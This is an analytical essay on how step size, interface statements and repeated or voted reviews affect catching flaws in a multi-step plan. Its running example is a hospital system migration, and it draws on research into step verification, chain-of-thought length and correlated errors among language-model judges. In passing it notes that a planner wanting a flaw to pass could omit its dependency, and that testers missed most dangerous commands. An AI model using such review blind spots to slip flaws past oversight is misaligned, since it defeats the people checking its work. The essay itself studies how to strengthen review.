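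Filling in the finer table's 2,016 pairs would take nearly 17 hours at half a minute per pair. Mukherjee and colleagues had language models find the earlier steps that each step in a mathematical solution relied on, either by asking about one pair at a time or by asking for all of a step's premises at once. Asking pair by pair was more expensive and worked worse overall. On correct solutions, GPT-4o found 99% of the true links pair by pair, compared with 94% when asked for all the premises at once, but the share of listed links that were wrong rose from about a tenth to a quarter. It tended to include steps that mattered only indirectly. On flawed solutions, asking pair by pair also found slightly fewer of the true links.

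### What a fragment has to carry

A step on its own may not contain enough information for anyone to judge it. Fact-checkers have the same difficulty when they break a text into single facts. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) give the example of a program that takes a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson and extracts the claim that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Without the rest of the text, a fact-checker can mistake evidence about someone else with the same name for support. Gunjal and Durrett call such a fact "too atomic".

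They propose that a fragment should meet two conditions. The first, which they call decontextuality, is that it should mean the same thing alone as it did in the original text. The second is that it should be minimal, which means that of all the rewordings that preserve the meaning, the best is the one that the most evidence documents would support. For example, "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough to identify her. Adding her date of birth and her club gives the checker two more facts to confirm, and many documents about her will mention neither.

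Extra context can cause false alarms, because one unsupported detail may cause an otherwise correct claim to be rejected. To estimate how often this happens, Gunjal and Durrett took a dataset of 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers, broke the answers into single facts and had a language model add context to each. They then generated evidence that supported the original fact but left out a detail from the added context. The verdict changed from supported to unsupported for about 4% of claims with a cautious method of adding context and about 13% with a freer one. After checking these cases by hand, they estimated the share with a real problem at about 6% on average.

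At that rate, about four of the hospital's 64 single-action steps would be at risk of rejection over something the action itself doesn't do. The true number would probably be lower, since Gunjal and Durrett wrote the evidence specifically to expose the problem. Still, this risk is a drawback of giving every reviewer a long preamble.

Context also takes time to read. The table below shows how many actions all the reviewers together would read if Rent's rule gives the number of outside links and each link adds one more action.

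| What comes with each step | m = 1 | m = 4 | m = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| The actions it is linked to | 256 | 174 | 127 |
| All earlier actions | 2,080 | 544 | 160 |

When each step is a single action, including the actions linked to it quadruples the reading, and including everything earlier multiplies it by more than 30. Reading this context uses up some of the time that small steps save.

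Supplying only the linked actions gives the checker less to read, but someone has to identify them correctly. Mukherjee and colleagues define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps from which a checker can verify it. They consider a missing premise much worse than an extra one, because it undermines the judgment of that step and of everything built on it. In most tests, the larger models found roughly 90% or more of the premises on a list that another model had drawn up. Giving the checker those premises instead of the full text produced more false alarms in some models. On fully correct school-level solutions, the small Llama 3.1 8B judged 92% of steps correctly with the full text but only 65% with premises alone, whereas GPT-4o did slightly better with premises.

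These results come from mathematical solutions, in which a step usually draws on a few earlier lines. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that minimal context works when dependencies are explicit but becomes fragile when they are implicit in ordinary prose. On a task where each number was the sum of the two above it, checkers judged single additions very well with only those two numbers as context. For solutions written in natural language, the researchers had checkers judge whole paragraphs with all the earlier text as context. With Qwen2.5-72B as the checker, this scored 75 out of 100 on competition problems, against 67 for the premise method of Mukherjee and colleagues.

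Fang and colleagues say the two methods differ in the size of the piece as well as the context, so the gap can't be attributed to context alone. Their advice still seems sensible for the hospital, whose plan is closer to ordinary prose than to a pyramid of sums. If the planner hasn't written down the dependencies, reviewers are probably better off with too much context than with someone's guess at the right amount.

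### Interface statements

The planner can write down dependencies in an interface statement. For action 58, the planner might write, "Needs a complete backup of the old system until noon on Monday," and for action 30, "After this, no backup of the old system exists." Anyone comparing the two entries would see the contradiction, even without knowing how to delete or restore a backup.

The statements also let a reviewer who sees only one step catch a flaw that involves a later step. If action 30 deletes a backup and its sheet includes the line "action 58 needs the backup until Monday", the reviewer can see that the deletion is wrong. Without that line, they would have to read 28 more actions to find the problem.

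Each step then requires two checks. Its reviewer has to confirm that the step delivers what its statement guarantees, provided the needs listed there are met. Someone also has to confirm that every need has a matching guarantee and that nothing later cancels that guarantee. An unchecked guarantee is worse than none, because other reviewers will rely on it.

An interface statement helps only with dependencies that someone has listed. If the planner had remembered that action 58 needs the backups, action 30 would probably not delete them, so the dependencies most likely to be missing are the ones most likely to hide a flaw. A planner who wanted a flaw to get through could also leave its dependency off the list. If the planner lists 90% of crossing dependencies at every step size, smaller steps leave more unlisted. Under Rent's rule with the numbers above, about ten would go unlisted at m =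 1, between five and six at m = 4, and three at m = 16.

Even a complete list of pairs would miss some flaws, like the eight outages, which need a running total. To catch them, each statement should give amounts as well as conditions, such as "takes the records offline for five minutes" or "uses 60% of the network from 2 to 3 a.m.", and one person should add up the amounts across the whole plan. This only works for quantities that someone thought to include.

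### The local-checkability assumption

Theories of step-by-step checking usually avoid these problems by assumption. Balcan and colleagues, for example, assume that a checker can judge each step "locally", from the problem and the steps before it. In their model, the checker may give any answer on the steps after the first wrong one.

Under that assumption, the checker would find all of the hospital's boundary flaws. By action 58, it has already seen that action 30 deletes the backups. By the seventh outage, it has seen the other six and can tell that the total has passed 30 minutes. But local checking in this sense means judging each action with up to 63 others as context. That may be reasonable for a program that can hold the whole plan in view, but a person would have to read the 2,080 actions counted in the table above and, when reviewing action 58, would still have to remember one line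 about backups from 28 actions earlier.

Even a perfect local checker can approve a plan that fails. Balcan and colleagues note that their model does not certify that the steps make progress towards a solution. They suggest that this matters more when checking a proof than when checking that no action in a plan is unsafe. The hospital needs both kinds of check. If no action gives the night staff passwords for the new system, every action may still be valid given the ones before it, but nobody on the wards will be able to open a patient's record on Sunday night.

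## When an intermediate step size is best

Smaller steps help the hospital's reviewers see internal flaws, but they also turn more of the plan's dependencies into crossings between steps. An intermediate size may be best, depending on how fast each risk changes with m, but for many plausible values one of the extremes is better.

### One risk alone

Suppose reviewers miss an average of c·m^s flaws in a step of m actions, where c and s are constants. The plan has T/m steps, so over the whole plan they miss

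$$\frac{T}{m}\cdot c\,m^{s} = c\,T\,m^{s-1}$$

If s is above 1, smaller steps reduce the total number of missed flaws, and the hospital should use 64 single actions. If s is below 1, smaller steps increase the total, and one block is best. If s is exactly 1, step size makes no difference. Going from steps of four to single actions cuts the missed flaws to a quarter when s = 2, while the same change doubles them when s = 0.5.

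The number of flaws in a step grows in proportion to m, so s is above 1 exactly when the miss rate b(m) also rises with m. A formula of this kind never switches between rising and falling, so it can't put the best size in the middle. The reviewer described earlier does have a best size, but only because there are two opposing problems, too little context at one extreme and too much to read at the other. If b(m) only rises with m, an intermediate size can be best only if some other drawback grows with the number of boundaries.

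### Adding a risk at every crossing

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose reviewers miss 0.0005m internal flaws per action, where m is the number of actions in each step. If one action in 20 has a flaw, reviewers miss 1% of flaws in single actions, 4% in steps of four and 64% in the whole block of 64 actions. The total over the block is 0.032m missed flaws. This is the case s = 2.

Suppose also that each crossing dependency has a 0.5% chance of containing a boundary flaw that nobody catches. Under Rent's rule with the earlier numbers, the plan has 96 crossings at m = 1, and the count falls as m^(−0.4). The expected number of flaws that survive review is then

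$$L(m) = 0.032\,m + 0.48\,m^{-0.4}$$

If flaws are rare and independent, the chance that none survives is e^(−L). Under the same assumptions, this is also the assurance, because the number of flaws reviewers catch gives no information about the number they miss.

| Actions per step (m) | Internal flaws missed | Boundary flaws missed | Total, L | Chance that no flaw survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
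| 1 | 0.032 | 0.480 | 0.512 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.364 | 0.428 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.128 | 0.276 | 0.404 | 67% |
| 8 | 0.256 | 0.209 | 0.465 | 63% |
| 16 | 0.512 | 0.158 | 0.670 | 51% |
| 64 (one block) | 2.048 | 0 | 2.048 | 13% |

At the best step size, a slightly larger step would add as many internal misses as it removes boundary misses. This size is m = 3.6, so the hospital can do no better than steps of four. Any size from two to six actions is within two percentage points of the best, so the hospital needs only a rough idea of the right size. Outside that range, making steps too big is worse here than making them too small. Single actions do 7 points worse than steps of four, steps of 16 do 16 points worse, and the single block does 54 points worse.

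The count of crossings at m = 16 is probably too high, but this doesn't change the conclusion, because steps of 16 would reach only 60% even with no boundary flaws.

### How easily the answer changes

The peak at four depends heavily on the invented inputs. This table gives the chance that no flaw survives when only one input is changed at a time.

| Change to the example | m = 1 | m = 4 | m = 16 | One block |
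| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 67% | 51% | 13% |
| Risk per crossing is 0.05% | 92% | 86% | 59% | 13% |
| Risk per crossing is 5% | 1% | 6% | 12% | 13% |
| The plan is a chain | 71% | 82% | 59% | 13% |
| Every action depends on every other | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 13% |

A tenfold cut in the risk per crossing makes single actions the best step size. They already beat pairs once the risk falls below about 0.14%. Interface statements could achieve that cut if the planner listed 90% of the crossing dependencies, someone checked every listed one without error, and the unlisted ones were no riskier than the rest, which is doubtful.

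The hospital can get most of the benefit of that cut without splitting the plan differently. If it keeps its steps of four, the chance of a clean plan rises from 67% to 86%, and switching to single actions adds another 6 points. The hospital would probably gain more from checking its boundaries than from moving them, unless its current step size is far from the best one.

The plan in which every action depends on every other has no intermediate optimum at any level of risk. Each action added to the step size removes the same 32 crossings, so L is a straight line. The block is best when the risk per crossing is above 0.1%, and single actions are best when it is below that. An intermediate optimum therefore requires both a second source of loss and diminishing returns, meaning that joining the first few actions removes many crossings and joining more removes fewer.

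The example also assumes that reviewers of single actions miss only 1% of flaws, which is optimistic, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. If reviewers missed an extra 10% of flaws at every step size, the best figure would drop from 67% to 48%, but the best size would still be 3.6 actions. If they missed more flaws only in long runs of tiny steps, because approving had become a habit, the best size would be larger.

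### A formula from machine reasoning

A similar trade-off arises when a language model solves a problem. The model can write out its reasoning in steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, and each step can do a little work or a lot. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, derive a best number of steps for a problem with T additions that a model solves in N equal steps. The probability of a correct answer is

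$$A(N) = a\left[\left(1-\frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^{N}$$

M is the model's capability, roughly the largest number of additions it can do at once (unrelated to m). Each step contains T/N additions, and the chance of getting its result wrong is (T/N)/M. The model may also write down the wrong sub-problem, for instance by picking the wrong numbers to add next. The chance of that is T/C per step, however small the step is, where C is the largest problem the model has learned to handle. The factor a doesn't depend on N.

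Taking the logarithm of A(N) and setting its slope to zero gives the best number of steps:

$$N^{*} = \frac{T\,Z}{M\,(Z+1)}, \qquad Z = W_{-1}\!\left(-\frac{1-T/C}{e}\right)$$

W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, which gives the w for which w·e^w equals a given number. If T/C is between 0 and 1, Z is below −1 and N* is positive.

Accuracy peaks only because of the fixed error T/C. Without that error, accuracy would keep rising with N towards a·e^(−T/M). The table uses invented values, T = 64 and M = 80, and leaves out a, which scales every figure in a row equally.

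| Number of steps (N) | 1 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with no fixed error | 20% | 41% | 42% | 44% | 45% |
| Accuracy with a fixed error of 1% per step | 20% | 39% | 40% | 37% | 23% |

For the row with the fixed error, the formula gives N* = 6.2. Reducing the fixed error to 0.01% would raise N* to 57, just as lowering the crossing risk in the hospital example made the smallest steps best.

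According to the formula, harder problems need more steps and more work in each step, while more capable models need fewer steps. This last result depends on the assumption that capability reduces mistakes in doing a step but not in choosing it. Wu and colleagues based the assumption on their own small models, the largest of which wrote down sub-problems about as reliably as the smallest. If stronger models were also much better at choosing the next step, they might do best with as many steps as weaker ones, or more.

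Wu and colleagues also consider a more general case, in which the error per step can follow other curves. They prove that accuracy tends to zero as the number of steps grows without limit, and they derive a lower bound on N* that rises for harder problems and falls for more capable models. This result is weaker than the one for the simple formula, because N* itself might not follow the same trends as its lower bound.

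### Testing the formula

In their best-controlled test, Wu and colleagues trained small language models of five to nine layers on addition problems, with a marker that set how many additions the model did in each step. On problems with 24 additions, one model got 96% right in five steps, 94% in eight, 89% in 12 and 68% in 24. Accuracy hardly changed near the peak, as in the hospital example, but doing one addition at a time was clearly worse. Because the researchers set the step size, the difference can't have come from models writing more on problems they were more likely to get wrong.

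They then tested existing models from the Qwen2.5 family on hard competition mathematics. The best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. They sampled 60 solutions to each of 30 questions per model, and varied the length by using worked examples at three levels of detail. They counted each line of text as a step and grouped lengths into bins five lines wide, so both figures are rough. Harder problems also tended to need longer solutions. For the smallest model, the correlation between difficulty and best length was 0.57.

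These experiments test producing answers, where each extra step is new work that can go wrong. T/C therefore has no direct equivalent in reviewing a finished plan. The closest equivalent is the crossing risk, especially in a chain, where each extra step adds one crossing.

The result about capability may still partly apply. In the worked example, if the hospital found reviewers who missed half as many internal flaws but just as many boundary flaws, the best step size would rise from 3.6 actions to 5.9. If the new reviewers missed half as many of both kinds, the best size would remain 3.6.

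### Options per decision

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, reach an intermediate optimum without a separate fixed error. They treat each step as a choice among K options, and they argue that the chance of choosing wrongly grows as K^(2/d). Here d is the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. In the simplest case, n such choices in a row can distinguish K^n answers. For a problem with a fixed number of possible answers, the total error is proportional to

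$$n\,K^{2/d} = \frac{\ln(\text{number of answers})}{\ln K}\;K^{2/d}$$

Setting the slope to zero gives K = e^(d/2). When d = 3, the best number of options is about 4.5.

For a problem with 4,096 possible answers and d = 3, choosing among all of them at once gives an error of 256 in the formula's units. Two choices among 64 options each give 32, four choices among eight give 16, six choices among four give 15, and 12 choices between two give 19. Almost all the benefit comes from the first few splits, and after that the curve is flat again. Even a choice between very few options carries an error of at least one unit, which has the same effect as the fixed error in the formula for additions.

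The same calculation shows when extra steps are harmful. A model can stretch its reasoning over more steps than the problem requires, with several routes to the same answer, so that each step decides less. Stretching helps up to a point if the original steps had more than e^(d/2) options, but only adds error if they had fewer. Nadgir and colleagues found this pattern in small models they trained on artificial logic problems.

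Their evidence from larger models is weaker, as they acknowledge. Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 made the fewest errors at intermediate lengths on several sets of math problems. The researchers split the hardest set into four difficulty groups, choosing the cutoffs that gave the clearest pattern, but the most difficult group still had no clear optimum. They also limit their theory to tasks where the model can tell which next steps are plausible, which excludes open-ended work.

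The number e^(d/2) is of little direct use to the hospital. A reviewer either approves or rejects a step, whether it has one action or 64, so K is always 2. Longer steps are harder to review because there is more to read and there are more interactions, and d doesn't measure either.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) derive another U-shaped error curve in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. In their theory, each reasoning step moves a belief towards the truth but also adds noise. They prove that some number of steps is best, but the proof needs an extra source of error that grows with the number of steps. They attribute this error to uneven quality in the questions the language model generates for itself. If every step had the same weight and every question were equally good, the error would settle towards a fixed level, and extra steps would do no harm. So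 in all three theories, the optimum depends on some harm that keeps growing as steps are added.

### Does length itself cause the errors?

In many experiments on reasoning models, accuracy rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer. Most of these experiments did not set the size or number of steps, so something else may have caused the fall.

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at 93% for solutions of moderate length and dropped to 44% for the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking showed almost no drop, getting 84% of its longest solutions right. The paper treats unusual length in DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that the model is struggling. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that each combination of task and model has its own best length, but like the first paper, it let the models decide how much to write. It suggests that long answers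 may contain more backtracking and wrong turns.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea on ten models. The researchers generated 16 solutions to each question and compared them with each other, so that harder questions couldn't explain the result. Shorter solutions were usually more accurate, but the share of steps in abandoned attempts predicted errors more consistently than length did. When they deleted failed attempts from solutions that had gone wrong and let the model continue, accuracy rose substantially. This suggests that the content of the extra steps, rather than their number, is a cause of the errors.

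Another possibility is that the average covers different problems at different lengths. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, stopped models at regular intervals and asked for an answer. For one small model, average accuracy among the solutions still running at each length fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But the solutions still running at 4,096 tokens had improved by 8.5 points since 2,048. The average fell because the model finished easier problems early, and the shift toward harder ones lowered it by 16.8 points.

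Longer reasoning hurt accuracy slightly in that study. When the model continued from 379 places in its reasoning where it already had the right answer, its accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, mostly because of a few problems. Even a perfect rule for when to stop would have raised accuracy by only about two points.

Random variation between attempts can also make an intermediate length best. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained versions of the same models with different penalties for length. One model scored 24.7% on a set of competition problems with about 6,600 tokens per answer, but 19.5% with more than 12,000. Across the models and tasks in the study, the most common answer over many attempts generally kept improving with length, even where single attempts became less accurate because their answers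 were more scattered. The best length for one attempt may therefore be too short when a system can make many attempts and take a vote.

A long chain can also be reliable. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave 16 models simple logical deductions of up to 128 steps. All five models trained to give short, direct answers made no mistakes at that length, although each had only about 20 trials. With a fixed error of 1% per step, they would have got 28% right. One small reasoning model fell to 70%, so the fixed error seems to vary a lot between models. For some, it is probably close to zero on easy steps.

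These objections weaken the evidence from solutions whose length the model determined, including much of the evidence for the fall from 14 steps to 4. They don't account for the addition experiment's result, because the researchers set the step size and the problems were equally hard. An intermediate step size can clearly be best, but a peak in observational data is weak evidence that it is. In the hospital's old reviews, for instance, medium-sized steps might look best only because they covered the routine parts of the work.

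### The ideal size of a software module

Software engineers had a similar argument in the 1990s about the size of modules, the separate parts of a program. Several studies had found that medium-sized modules had the fewest faults per line of code. *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2000) lists sizes that others had proposed, including 83 statements, 225 lines, 400 lines and 877 lines. The studies covered different programming languages, but such a wide range is a reason to doubt that any of these numbers reflects a general limit on what people can understand.

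Les Hatton, a software researcher, offered an explanation based on memory. As El-Emam and colleagues describe it, programmers can keep about seven pieces of information in short-term memory. A module that fits is easy to reason about, but a larger one forces them to rely on long-term memory, where retrieval is less reliable. Hatton also argued that modules too small to fill short-term memory use it inefficiently, so very small modules would be worse too. Others called this the "Goldilocks conjecture". Fenton and Neil (1999) reviewed the evidence in *A critique of software defect prediction models* and concluded that the conjecture lacked support.

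El-Emam and colleagues attributed the apparent optimum partly to dividing the number of faults by module size. Suppose modules of 50, 200 and 1,000 lines all have two faults each, and modules of 2,000 lines have eight. Per thousand lines, that is 40, 10, 2 and 4 faults. By this measure, 1,000-line modules look best and the smallest look worst, although no module has fewer faults than the smallest ones. Dividing by size makes small modules look bad whenever the number of faults grows more slowly than size. The researchers did the same calculation with data on smoking and lung cancer. Deaths per pack of cigarettes were lowest at around three-quarters of a pack a day, although that is not the safest amount to smoke.

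The hospital's calculation also divides by size, because L(m) is the number of missed flaws per action multiplied by 64. This is valid when the amount of work is fixed and only the number of pieces changes. If splitting a 1,000-line module into 20 modules of 50 lines left two faults in each, the program would go from two faults to 40. This could happen if, as some of the early studies suggested, faults in the connections between modules are spread fairly evenly across modules, so that each additional module adds more of them. These added faults are equivalent to the crossing risk in the hospital's plan.

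Splitting a large module may not produce pieces like the small modules in the data, because those contained different code and people may have tested them more heavily or used them more often. On the web page *New Directions*, Fenton points out that nobody observes faults in a module that nobody tests or uses, and says that the link between size and fault density is not causal. Fenton found no support for the common belief that small modules have fewer faults per line, or for Hatton's evidence that they have more.

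El-Emam and colleagues also tested whether the risk of a fault jumps once a module passes a certain size, as the memory theory predicts. They used data on 326 modules from three commercial systems, including faults that users encountered after release. Larger modules were more likely to have a fault, but a model with a threshold fitted no better than one without. This is good evidence against a sharp limit, at least in those systems, and the hospital would be wrong to assume that steps of seven actions are safe and steps of eight are not. The study doesn't show whether splitting a large module reduces the total number of faults, because the researchers recorded only whether each module had at least one.

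The wider question of how size relates to faults remains open. Tahir, Bennin and colleagues were still examining how size affects defect prediction two decades later, in *Does class size matter?* (2021). When the hospital tests its reviewers with planted flaws, it should compare the total number missed across the whole plan, including flaws between steps, rather than the number missed per step.

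## Repeated checks and the case for the smallest steps

In the calculations so far, each step was reviewed once. The hospital could instead ask several people to review each step, so that one may catch what another misses. The strongest argument for splitting a task as finely as possible depends on the fact that small steps take little effort to check again. It comes from an experiment in which a small language model carried out more than a million steps without a mistake.

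### A million moves

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models that wrote out the whole solution at once usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

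Meyerson and colleagues made a separate request to the model for every move. Each request contained a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current positions of the disks. The model returned the next move and the new positions, which went into the request for the following move. The researchers repeated each request until one answer was k = 3 votes ahead of every other.

The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is small and cheap and does no extended reasoning. It got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, so voting prevented about a thousand mistakes and left none. Most of the cost came from the first three votes on each move, because few moves needed more.

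The result makes sense if models fail at long puzzles because small random errors accumulate, since voting is a good remedy for random errors. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that accuracy on a version of the same puzzle falls with length as it would if such errors were accumulating, and attributes the fall to them rather than to a failure of reasoning.

### Why small pieces win

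Suppose the task has T moves, the system asks for m moves at a time, and the model gets each move right with probability p. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the correct answer to each request has only one rival, which gets a single move wrong. The correct answer then has probability p^m and the rival has probability (1 − p)p^(m−1). The ratio between them is (1 − p)/p, whatever the value of m. If p is above one half, the chance that the correct answer wins the vote on one piece is

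$$P_{\text{piece}} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

The system has to win T/m of these votes, so its chance of completing the whole task is

$$P_{\text{task}} = \left[1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right]^{-T/m}$$

At a fixed k, this formula favours *larger* pieces, because there are fewer votes to win. Small pieces win on cost. Two long answers count as the same only if every move matches, so the system has to pay for more and more answers before enough of them agree. If the model charges c per move, the expected cost is about

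$$\text{cost} \approx \frac{c\,T\,k}{p^{\,m-1}(2p-1)}$$

The lead k needed for a given reliability grows with the logarithm of T, so the cost grows roughly as p^(−m) T ln T. The table applies these formulas to the 20-disk puzzle, using p = 0.99 to represent a worse model than the one in the experiment.

| Moves per request (m) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success with k = 3 | 34% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
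| Lead needed for a 95% chance | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Cost of that, relative to asking once for every move | 4.1 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 70,000 |

Asking for 1,000 moves at a time is hopeless, but asking for ten costs only about 10% more than asking for one. By these formulas, the pieces need to be short enough that the model often gets a whole piece right, but not as short as possible.

The formulas make large pieces look better than they are, though, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. With 100 moves per request, the model would get everything right 37% of the time and give the one rival answer 0.4% of the time. The remaining 63% would be other wrong answers, which the formula includes in the cost but leaves out of the vote. The formulas also assume p is the same at every size, although models tend to become less reliable as their answers get longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds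 moderate evidence that errors in long tasks make later errors more likely, which would also count against large pieces.

### When the votes share a mistake

Voting works best when errors in the votes are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a similar proposal, assumes they are because each request uses a different random seed. But a different seed changes only the model's random choices, so a model that misunderstands a step will probably do so with most seeds.

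Meyerson and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether the model's errors are independent across repeated runs. When they ran the model twice on 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than the one or two that independence would predict. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, often because the reasoning had become confused and circular. The system therefore threw away replies that were too long or in the wrong format, which reduced the number of shared mistakes.

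One move still took 18 rounds of voting. In some of the wrong replies, the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one. The correct answer eventually won, but Meyerson and colleagues warn that one step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task.

That happened in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two equal rows of coloured pieces swap places along a line. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on it, with the model making one move per request. With 13 pieces of each colour, the puzzle takes 195 moves, far fewer than the million in the Hanoi experiment. Yet o4-mini could not get past 11 pieces of each colour, even with voting.

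o4-mini got most moves right almost every time, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, usually because it lost count of a long row of identical pieces. Extra votes don't help on these moves because the wrong answer gets the most votes, so the length of the task mattered less than its hardest move.

Pushkin and Abbé got better results by using larger pieces where the votes disagreed. Their system asked the model for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before, and counted each reply's answer for the disputed move. o4-mini then solved 76% of the 13-piece puzzles, at nearly five times the cost of simple voting. A one-move piece was too small for one hard move in a longer puzzle. GPT-5.2 got that move right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

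A small step isn't necessarily easy. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 could not reliably tell whether the string 11000 has an even or odd number of ones.

### Carrying out a plan and judging one

The Hanoi system carried out a strategy that Meyerson and colleagues had supplied in advance, and they also decided what counted as a step. The model needed only the disk positions and the previous move to work out the next move, but a reviewer could not judge whether the hospital's action 30 is safe from any short summary of the first 29.

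The experiment's Tower of Hanoi strategy works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, a model that followed it perfectly would build the tower on the wrong peg, even if every vote were unanimous. A plan reviewer has to catch this sort of flaw, and the experiment doesn't show whether voting on small steps would catch it.

Meyerson and colleagues tried a version in which the system chose its own steps for multiplying large numbers. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but multiplication has a single right answer and well-known ways to divide it up.

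Small steps may work less well when a later step has to combine many earlier results. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) divided the same five-part tax decision among different numbers of AI workers. One worker got 72% of cases right, two or three workers got 83%, and five workers got 77%. With only 40 cases, the gap between 83% and 77% could be due to chance. With five workers, 39 of the 46 wrong results first went wrong in the last part, which relied on all the others. When Santos replaced one part's result with a plausible but false record, accuracy fell by 32 points with one worker and by 46 to 49 points with several.

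The cost argument doesn't apply to review. Small steps did better in the Hanoi experiment because long answers rarely match. A reviewer answers "approve" or "reject" whether a step has one action or 64, so two reviewers can easily give matching answers even on a long step. Small steps can still be better for review, but only if b(m) rises with m.

Voting can also make a weak reviewer worse. The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. If every tester had that chance of blocking each dangerous command, and they voted until one side led by three votes, they would block only 0.4%. If five testers checked each command and one rejection was enough to stop it, they would block 52%. For serious flaws, the hospital should probably let any reviewer stop a step, even though this will also produce more false alarms.

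*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested voting on a task closer to review, in which language models checked the steps of mathematical solutions. Voting lowered one model's score on altered problems from 76% to 32%. The paper attributes this to voting reinforcing a model's wrong habits, but that can't fully explain the drop. A majority goes wrong only on problems where single judgments are wrong at least half the time, so voting alone could not take an accuracy of 76% below 52%. Something else probably differed between the two runs. The best score for locating errors, 82%, came from a model that was given extra training and then used voting, which fits the general point that voting helps once a reviewer is usually right.

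### Flaws that every reviewer misses

Suppose that 0.1% of steps contain a flaw that every available reviewer would approve. In a plan of 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one such flaw is

$$1-0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

and it stays at 63% however many times the reviewers repeat each check. For a plan of 64 steps it is about 6%. As with other flaws, grouping the same actions into larger steps doesn't lower the figure by itself.

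In the Hanoi experiment, voting never failed in about a million moves, so the rate of such moves was probably below three in a million for that model and that puzzle. There is no reason to expect a rate that low in the review of a hospital plan, partly because reviewers who see only one of the steps involved in a boundary flaw will all miss it. For example, ten people who read action 30 by itself will all approve the deletion of the backups.

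Some flaws are harder to see than others, even if not everyone misses them. Han works out how this affects repeated checks when any rejection stops the work. If each check independently has a chance α of missing a given flaw, and α varies from flaw to flaw, then the share of flaws that survive r checks is the average of α^r. This is higher than the average α raised to the power r, because the flaws that survive the early checks tend to be the hardest to see.

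In Han's example, one check misses 30% of flaws.

| Number of checks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws missed if checks are independent | 30% | 9% | 0.24% | 0.0006% |
| Flaws missed if some flaws are harder to see | 30% | 15% | 5% | 2% |

The second check is still well worth having. But ten checks miss about one flaw in 55, whereas they would miss only about one in 170,000 if they were independent. If there are also some flaws that nobody ever catches, the bottom row levels off at their share. Han shows that too many checks can even make the work that passes less reliable. This happens when sound work that nearly always passes is rarer than flawed work that nearly always passes, so the extra checks eliminate more good work than bad.

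How many flaws do reviewers miss together in practice? In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the nine agreed unanimously, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel of n judges is worth with the formula

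$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\phi}$$

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel. Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, since the right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and people often disagree about such sentences.

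*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) avoided that problem by using mathematics questions with definite answers. All 67 models got the same 17 of 330 questions wrong, or 5.2%, so no way of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. With only 17 such questions, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen also predicted this share from how often pairs of models failed together, and got only 2.1% to 2.3%. The hospital therefore can't rely on comparing its reviewers two at a time, and has to count the flaws that all of them miss.

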